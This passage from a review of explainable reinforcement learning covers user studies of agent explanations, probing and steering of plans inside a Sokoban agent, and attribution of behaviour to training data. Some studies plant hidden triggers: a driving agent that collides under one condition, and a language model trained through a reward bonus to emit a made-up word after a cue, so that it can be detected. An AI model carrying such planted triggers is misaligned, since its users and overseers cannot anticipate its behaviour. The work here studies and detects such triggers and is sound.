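The second study was a debugging task. Amitai and colleagues built a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then switched policies and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After practising on a different faulty agent, they all watched the same two videos of the colliding agent, proposed hypotheses, and then checked them with their tool. The researchers scored the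 answers from 0 to 3.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
| Mean score for first hypotheses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better hypotheses than the ASQ-IT group but gave worse final answers. Three of its five members first suspected the exact trigger, then dropped it for a more general answer that was only partly right. One complained that even 100 videos would not help, because the videos could not refute anything. With ASQ-IT, a user who suspected that lane 2 mattered could request clips in which the agent was in a different lane, above another car, and check whether it still lost control.

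It is unclear why the first hypotheses differed, since both groups had seen the same videos of this agent. Amitai and colleagues suggest that practising with HIGHLIGHTS encouraged people to stay close to the examples they saw, while ASQ-IT encouraged broader ideas, such as changes of speed. The groups were small, so the difference could also be due to chance. Because the ASQ-IT group started lower, it also had more room to improve.

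ASQ-IT users reported higher satisfaction and felt more in control, but half of them had not found the fault. One became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The task also suited the tool, because the researchers defined the fault's trigger with terms from its menus. If the agent had failed above a certain speed, users could not have searched for that condition, and speed was among the things that lay users in the first study most wanted to specify.

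### Images on which the agent would act differently

Videos show what an agent does, but not which details of a scene made it act that way. Counterfactual images, also called counterfactual states, can help identify those details. If the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if one particular alien were missing, that alien seems to matter to the choice.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train extra networks to draw such images. Their method works as follows:

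1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. It trains against another network that tries to recover the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, and it learns to leave out whatever would make this possible.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the numbers contain little about the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities for the parts of the screen that are related to it.
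3. To find a counterfactual for a new action $a'$, the method starts from the agent's internal representation of the screen, the 256 numbers from which it computes its action. It looks for a nearby representation that makes $a'$ likely.
4. The generator draws a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

The search in the third step takes place in a compressed version of the agent's representation, because arbitrary changes to the original would lead to unrealistic pictures. If $z_0$ is the starting point in this compressed space, the search minimises

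$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(a' \mid z)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable.

The generated picture may not be a faithful explanation of the agent's behavior. The search ensures that the altered representation leads to $a'$, but the generator draws the picture afterwards, and the agent might not choose $a'$ if it received that picture. The generator can also make mistakes. In Seaquest, it once drew two submarines, although the game has only one. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders screens from 1 to 6, giving the generated ones an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97.

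Olson and colleagues then tested whether the images help people find a fault. They trained one ordinary Space Invaders agent and another that could not see its own ship. Their scores were almost equal. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and noted which objects each agent seemed to focus on. Finally, they saw a tally of their own notes and answered again.

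Half of the participants saw the generated images. The other half saw a real screen from a stock of 25 million. Among the screens where the agent had acted differently, this was the one whose internal representation in the agent was closest to that of the screen being explained.

| | Generated images (30 people) | Nearest real screen (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent from video alone | 57% | 63% |
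| Picked it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the exact fault afterwards | 60% | 17% |

None of the participants who later saw the generated images had identified the exact fault from the videos. The images revealed it because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them, while the ordinary agent's ship did. With the nearest real screens, the figure fell from 63% to 47%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Even 25 million screens often did not include a close match, so the "altered" screen might have many more aliens or show the ship somewhere else.

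Yet all 60 participants said they found the explanation useful, including those in a group whose answers got worse overall. A developer who relied on their opinions would have judged both methods successful.

The rise to 90% is one of the largest measured benefits of any explanation in this field, and unlike in most studies, participants also had to identify the cause of the fault. However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers discarded several other faults they tried, mostly because people could spot them just by watching the agent or because the agent learned to cope. They also raised a setting for the faulty agent so that its images would change more visibly. Participants had only four possible faults to choose from, one for each kind of object on the screen.

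*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the first method for generating counterfactuals for such agents. Huber and other colleagues later developed GANterfactual-RL, which doesn't need access to the agent's internal representation.

### Comparing methods on the same question

To compare different types of explanation, researchers need a question that any of them might help to answer. Several groups have trained agents on different reward functions in the same game and asked people to identify each agent's goals. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested video summaries and reward decomposition, together and separately, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and found significant benefits from both. For Ms. Pac-Man they implemented HRA, the algorithm whose components Juozapaitis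 and colleagues had found inconsistent, so the breakdowns may have helped people while partly misdescribing the agent. In the tests of GANterfactual-RL, users had to name the two sources of reward, such as dots or ghosts, that mattered most to an agent.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation methods by testing them on 100 people recruited online. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. For each question, participants saw one game screen with an explanation of what an agent would do there, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. They answered four questions per method, then rated the method from 1 to 5.

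| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Only the video beat this for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The reward forecast splits the expected return by time rather than by kind of reward, as reward decomposition does. The forecast did well only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), because no other goal had negative rewards and people could recognise it from the minus sign.

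People's ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. They thought they understood the agent almost as well from its next action as from the video, although they were right about half as often. They rated the reward forecast lowest on every question, although it had the second-highest accuracy. Confidence in individual answers was informative for the video, where 60.3% of the "very confident" answers were right, but misleading for the next action, where only 20.8% were. Towers and colleagues conclude that studies shouldn't use self-reports to judge whether an explanation works.

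The comparison put two of the methods at a disadvantage because they explain only the next action and were not designed to reveal a long-term goal. Some participants also wrote that the explanations or the task had confused them. SARFA's maps had usually scored best in Huber and colleagues' test with black pixels, but in this comparison the most common answer people gave after seeing them was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this happens because people assume that an agent with a given goal will look at the same things they would.

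## Reading plans inside a Sokoban agent

Videos and counterfactual images show what an agent does or would do, but not whether it plans ahead. Several researchers have looked for plans inside agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle that is hard to play well without foresight.

### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so many mistakes are permanent. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level impossible to solve. The player has to move that box out of the way instead and come back for it later.

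Programs that plan usually have a model of the game, which they use to simulate possible moves and compare the results. A model-free agent has no such model and learns only from its rewards. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an agent could still learn to plan. They built the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each time step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square. Each update to a square's numbers depends mainly on that square and its neighbours, although the network also passes around a summary of the whole board.

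A DRC can update its memory several times before each move. These internal steps are called ticks. With three ticks, the memory $s_t$ after observation $i_t$ is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

where $f$ is one pass through the network's stack of layers. The best-known version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without a memory and 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in ability to simulate the game.

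Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behaviour. They looked for an agent that copes with new layouts, learns from limited data and benefits from extra computation time. When they made trained DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. Planning would explain this improvement, but so might a complicated set of rules of thumb.

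### Linear probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the network's internals. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their DRC(3,3) agent played on an 8-by-8 board and solved 97.3% of new levels.

Their main tool was the linear probe, a very simple classifier that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, giving one score for each possible answer:

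$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ the list of weights for answer $k$. Suppose a square has only three activations, (0.9, 0.1, −0.4). If the weights for "a box will leave this square upwards" are (2, 0, −1), the score is 1.8 + 0 + 0.4 = 2.2. If the weights for "no box will leave this square" are (−1, 1, 1), the score is −1.2, so the probe predicts an upward push. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the agent's.

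Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The F1 score for an answer is high only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and is usually right when it gives that answer. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the agent's memory. The averages below come from the scores they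 report for each answer.

| Prediction | Probe's input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the board shows only what it holds, such as a wall or a box. The effect of a larger input is more informative. It doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the score of the probes on the agent's memory, evidently because the network has already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square it concerns.

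Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up". They gave probes a whole layer of the memory and trained them to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than their baseline, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. The agent's plan, at least in the form a linear probe can read, is therefore more like a set of directions tied to squares on the board than a list of moves in order.

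### How the plan develops

If the arrows are a plan, they should improve as the agent computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and read the arrows after each tick. The arrows' macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks, so they became better predictions of what the agent later did.

The researchers then watched plans form in levels they had designed for the purpose. Some routes grew forward from a box towards a target, and others backward from a target towards a box. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The researchers call the search parallel because several routes could grow during the same tick. Conventional search programs extend one route at a time, but a DRC updates every square at once.

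In other examples, the decoded plan changed as though the agent had found a fault in it. One plan sent a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked access to another box, but within a few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In another level, the plan initially routed two boxes to the same target, then routed one of them to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared. But when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan included the shortcut in only three of the five examples they show.

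These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them, and it is easy to read too much into moving arrows. Bush and colleagues found firmer support using levels they built with the corridor trap described earlier. If the plan grows backward from the far end, a longer corridor should require more time. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any extra time. As the corridors got longer, it needed one, then two, then three extra steps to solve at least half.

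### Changing the plan

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. A DRC has both an actor and a critic. Knowing where the boxes will go would help the critic estimate the return, so the network might store the arrows only for that purpose, while the actor chooses its moves in some other way. In CoinRun, the actor and critic did learn different things. Information can also be a by-product of another calculation and have no effect.

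Finding out requires an intervention. Atrey and colleagues had intervened on the state of the game, whereas Bush and colleagues left the game alone and changed the network's activations. They added a probe's weights for the desired answer to the activations at one square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

In the three-number example, adding the "never" weights changes the activations to (−0.1, 1.1, 0.6). The score for an upward push falls from 2.2 to −0.8, and the score for "never" rises from −1.2 to 1.8.

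The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short option. They added the "never" weights to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the weights of untrained, random probes.

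| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did much better, especially in layer 3. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed on squares the researchers had not altered, with arrows appearing along the rest of the long route. This would be expected if the network builds its plan around the inserted step.

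Interventions could also help the agent. In another 200 levels with the corridor trap, it solved none without extra time but the vast majority with it. Inserting a single arrow indicating that the agent would later enter the corridor let it solve levels it otherwise failed. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, this arrow worked very well, but an arrow indicating that the agent would push the first box out of the way did no better than a random change.

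Bush and colleagues also looked at when the plans appeared during training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose arrows the probes read most accurately also gained the most from five extra steps of thinking. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since many abilities improve together during training, but it agrees with the corridor experiments.

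### Walking in circles to gain time

Meanwhile, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained themselves. Their work is only a partly independent replication, because the two papers share an author and the later version of theirs adapts Bush and colleagues' probes. But their tests were harder, because they used difficult levels from a standard collection instead of designing their own, and tried to change the agent's next move at thousands of points in play.

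The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and it predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the activations to indicate a particular push produced that push in 49.3% of cases. The agent often resisted pushes that would leave a box stuck, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5%. The probe for the agent's own movements had an F1 score of 72.3%, but interventions based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more lenient measure, so an accurate probe may not show what controls the agent's next move.

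When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually returned to a better one. They suggest this may be because they had changed only one square, and the rest of the memory still contained the old plan.

They also explained an odd habit. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step cost it 0.1 points. An observer might take this for a fault. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to compute, which could be worth the cost because solving a level earned 10 points and one hasty push could make that impossible. They found several kinds of evidence for this in 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and in further tests:

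- Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete.
- On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times outside cycles. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles.
- Making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of the early cycles.
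- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of motionless steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their circling with standing still, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some cycles are probably accidental, but the interventions are strong evidence that most of them serve to gain time.

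The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. A developer who saw only the circling might have penalized it, removing the time the agent needed to avoid these mistakes.

### From readable plans to a mechanism

Probes show what information a network contains but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in the agent from the 2024 study. Each of the agent's three layers has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel has one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box off that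 square to the right.

They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold planned movements of the agent or the boxes. To test the labels, they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current screen. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone did not explain the difference.

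The next step was to examine the kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how each square's activations affect those of its neighbours. Suppose a box is in column 1 of a row and its target is in column 5, so the box has to leave columns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right. In simplified form, the "box right" channel develops like this:

1. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and activates the squares next to them in the plan, giving (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
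2. A forward kernel copies the activation from column 1 to column 2, and a backward kernel copies it from column 4 to column 3. The row is now (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), a complete route.
3. Negative signals at the target keep the route from running past it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative signals too.

Other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so that a route can turn. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so the agent prefers straight routes. If a route runs into an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative signal back along it and erase the last few steps, so that an alternative can form.

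When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The network also has separate long-term channels, which let it store a later push across a square without disturbing an earlier push across the same square in another direction.

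This mechanism supports the comparison with bidirectional search much better than pictures of growing arrows do, because the forward and backward steps are visible in the weights. It is less clear that the agent searches in the usual sense of comparing plans by their predicted value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this way. The later work shows that routes do compete, but a route's strength doesn't reflect the penalty for its steps. The agent tends to prefer short routes simply because they connect to the box first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

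The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own optimization process. Whether the label fits depends on how much competition between routes should count as optimization, but the description of the mechanism is the same either way.

### How far the interventions go

The interventions rule out the possibility that the arrows are mere by-products, at least for box movements. They do not show that the probes found exactly what the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Changing the path channels directly worked better than using probes, by the more generous measure:

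| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The improvement is small and within the margin of error for boxes, but large for the agent's own movements. The researchers explain that the agent-movement channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box. This may also partly explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with levels in which the agent only had to walk somewhere.

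The channels in the top row carry only the next action, so changing them is closer to controlling the agent's next move than to changing its plan. A high success rate is therefore not enough to identify a plan. Better evidence comes from interventions that alter a long sequence of later moves or change the decoded plan elsewhere on the board.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, points out that if several features contribute to a plan, researchers may have to change all of them to get a strong effect. Very large changes can fail because they produce activations the network never encountered in training. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, success fell when the changes were too weak or too strong.

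Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers extend the agent's abilities. In the 2024 study, they replaced the network's final layers, which only accept boards of one size, with probes that read the next action from the memory. Without retraining, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than its training levels in both dimensions. In the 2025 study, making the route-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong let it solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. These successes are modest, but few explanations of agents have led to a specific change in the network that worked as predicted.

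### Other agents

Sokoban and the DRC are unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. The network has only 1.29 million weights, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for information about each square. Plans also have obvious places to begin and end, at the boxes and targets. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

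The main findings hold across several training runs. The 2025 paper reports the same kinds of kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues found readable plans that affected behaviour in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, in one with nine layers and one tick, and in a network with no memory, where the plan developed from layer to layer. They also report preliminary probing results for a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man. But they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment, where there may be no grid and no obvious concepts to probe for.

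Researchers have since used probes on different systems. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies them to driving policies to look for the car's plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe predicted the next action of an agent based on the language model GPT-OSS-20B with 66.49% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for longer sequences of actions. The probe had two layers, so it could do more of the calculation itself than a linear probe could. A one-layer probe reached only 50.6%. Without interventions, neither figure would show that the agent acts on a plan.

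Finding the right concepts and experiments takes a lot of human work, and AI systems can now do part of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results or internet access. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings from the original paper. That paper came out in 2025, so it may have been in the underlying models' training data. But another research system using the same models recovered at most 19.2%, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. The group was best at finding information with probes and worse at using it to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and it didn't discover that the Sokoban agent plans in both directions.

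## BXRL: measuring a behaviour and tracing it to training data

The plans inside the Sokoban agent account for its moves in one level, but some faults only become visible over many episodes. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that can choose from millions of songs but plays the same one for 10% of user queries. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so an explanation of any single recommendation would miss the fault. An explanation of the whole policy would mostly describe things the recommender does well. They therefore propose behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL), which makes the recurring behaviour itself the explanation target. This target was missing from their pooled count of papers.

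### Turning a behaviour into a number

Rachum and colleagues derive four properties of behaviour from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described behaviours as tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. A behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, it recurs across episodes, and a policy can show it strongly or weakly. It also has a limited scope, so only some situations or some kinds of action count. The robotaxi's tendency to brake too hard near cyclists fits this description, and its steering and its braking on an empty road are outside the scope.

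A behaviour measure is any function that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning more of the behaviour:

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. Suppose a developer suspects that a driving agent speeds up when it is too close to the car in front. The developer can collect $N$ observations in which another car is close ahead, and average the probability of accelerating:

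$$m(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(\text{faster} \mid o_i)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For four observations with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the measure is 0.4. A measure can also express a contrast. To find out why the agent accelerates instead of braking, the developer subtracts the probability of "slower" from the probability of "faster" and asks why the difference is high.

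The developer has to use the same observations to measure every policy. If the agent collected new ones by driving, a small change in its weights would lead it into different traffic, and the measure would depend on the simulator and chance as well as the network. With a fixed list of observations, the measure depends on the weights only through the network, which is differentiable. The developer can then calculate the gradient $\nabla_\theta m$, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the measure. The developer also doesn't need to run the simulator again for each measurement.

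However, the measure doesn't show how often the agent gets into these situations. A policy can behave arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so it may score high for a behaviour it never shows.

Someone also has to define the behaviour before measuring it, and several measures may fit the same behaviour. Rachum and colleagues use the example of overtaking, which starts with a move to the left. One policy might change lanes 20 metres behind the other car and another 10 metres behind. A measure based on observations at 20 metres would give the second policy a misleadingly low score, although both overtake. A full measure would also have to cover speeding up and moving back to the right.

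### Which experiences raised the measure

Once a behaviour is measured as a number, a developer can ask which training experiences increased it. Data attribution, the study of how individual pieces of training data affect a model, mostly assumes a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent's later data depend on what it has already learned. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by analysing one round of PPO training at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then trains on it, so the data are fixed within the round. They score each record, which is one time step with its state, action, reward and estimated advantage.

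The score comes from a method called TracIn. A training step on a record $z$ moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of that record's loss, $\ell$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the change in the measure is approximately

$$m(\pi_{\theta'}) - m(\pi_\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta m \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell$$

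Take a network with two weights, a measure with gradient $(1, 2)$, a loss with gradient $(0.5, -1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The inner product is $1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times (-1) = -1.5$, so the change is $-0.1 \times (-1.5) = +0.15$. If the measure was 0.40, training on this record would raise it to about 0.55. (Hu and colleagues express the training goal as something to maximise, so their formula has no minus sign.)

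Their two targets were the log-probability of one action in one state and an estimate of the return. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing these with a behaviour measure, but they haven't implemented this or any other explanation method. They suggest adapting SVERL, a framework based on Shapley values, in the same way. They also suggest adapting COUNTERPOL, which searches for the smallest policy change that gives a chosen return. The adapted version would search for the smallest change that lowers the collision measure from, say, 0.7 to 0.1.

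### What the scores found

One of Hu and colleagues' experiments comes close to explaining a behaviour. In a motorway simulation, they tracked which training records most increased the agent's tendency to slow down when it was right behind another car. Early in training, these were records in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came mainly from moments when the agent was close behind a car. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the pattern was lost in noise. The researchers found the same three phases in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm. This is a plausible account of how the agent learned when to slow down, but they did not test whether it would still learn this without the top records.

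They also looked at the records that most reduced the estimated return. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, many of these records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, so training was rewarding moves away from the goal and discouraging moves towards it.

Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores from a single round and retrained the agent from the same starting point. This mostly improved the return, while removing a similar number at random mostly reduced it. They then filtered every round, a procedure they call IIF. Across six tasks, IIF matched ordinary PPO's best performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds and 29% to 72% less running time. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text, filtering made training about four times as fast.

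Removing every record with a negative score was often a mistake. In a moon-landing task, it reduced the number of rounds needed by 8.9% on average, compared with 28.2% when the researchers removed only the worst eighth of those records. The scores are calculated for each record separately, but the effect of removing many records isn't the sum of their individual effects. Hu and colleagues tried several proportions and reported the best for each task, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

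The comparison with random removal is good evidence that the scores contain information about which data harm learning. It is weaker evidence that the scores can explain behaviour, because it only measures how removing a large group of records affects the return. A developer who wants to know why an agent tailgates needs scores that are accurate for individual records and for that specific behaviour.

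### Effects that one round does not capture

The formula is a local approximation that holds for small steps and plain gradient descent, but many agents train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. A score for one round also leaves out a record's later effects, because the record changes both the weights from which later training starts and the policy that collects later data.

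Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *RL-IF*, which shares several authors with IIF. In the moon-landing task, they found records that looked harmful within their own round but improved the agent later. They also developed a score that follows a record's effect through later rounds. To test both kinds of score on two simulated robots, they removed 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained over two rounds with newly collected experience, and checked whether the scores predicted the change in the target.

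| Score | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (running robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| One round only (TracIn) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Followed through later rounds | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect. The newer score is clearly better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak, even over just two rounds. On the much smaller FrozenLake, in tests that removed single records, the one-round score reached an ordinary correlation of 0.54 and the full version of the newer score reached 0.69. Filtering with the newer score also needed less data than IIF on all six tasks tested.

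These tests used an estimate of the return as the target. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether such methods can find the source of a specific behaviour. It plants a behaviour in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brief supervised training first linked the made-up word "frobnitz" in a prompt to the made-up word "QZXBT" in the response. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should pick out the responses that earned the bonus.

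In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing those responses and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The gradient methods found the right responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but mostly by finding the steps in which the model learned something. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. The training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. The methods couldn't have distinguished between responses within a step, because those responses all shared one gradient.

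Nautiyal then calculated gradients for individual responses, using newly generated ones because the logs didn't include the original text. After a correction for each response's probability under the model, the main gradient method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. With a new sample of responses from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A researcher with only one run and one sample could have reported either success or failure.

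More encouragingly, the gradient of the planted word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so attribution to parts of a response may work better than attribution to whole responses. Nautiyal used one small model and an algorithm other than PPO, so the results may not carry over to a driving agent. But anyone who traces a behaviour measure to training data should at least compare the result with a ranking by gradient size.

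### D'BEAST: replaying the training log

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, avoid the approximation by using an agent simple enough for an exact calculation. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator and has no neural network. It reduces each situation to seven coarse features, such as speed and lane position, and stores a Q-value for every combination of situation and action in a table. The researchers log every update to the table. They can then change some updates and replay the log in order, which gives exactly the table that the changed log would produce.

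They try to explain decisions by the agent's bad experiences, which are updates from moments when something went wrong. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode, and leaving the road costs 100 points. Smaller hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian, cost 1 point. The researchers compare three replays:

- FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained agent.
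- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties.

The agent trained in six stages, and each replay changed only one stage's updates (for the full task, only those from its final 1,200 episodes). The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal.

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
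| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

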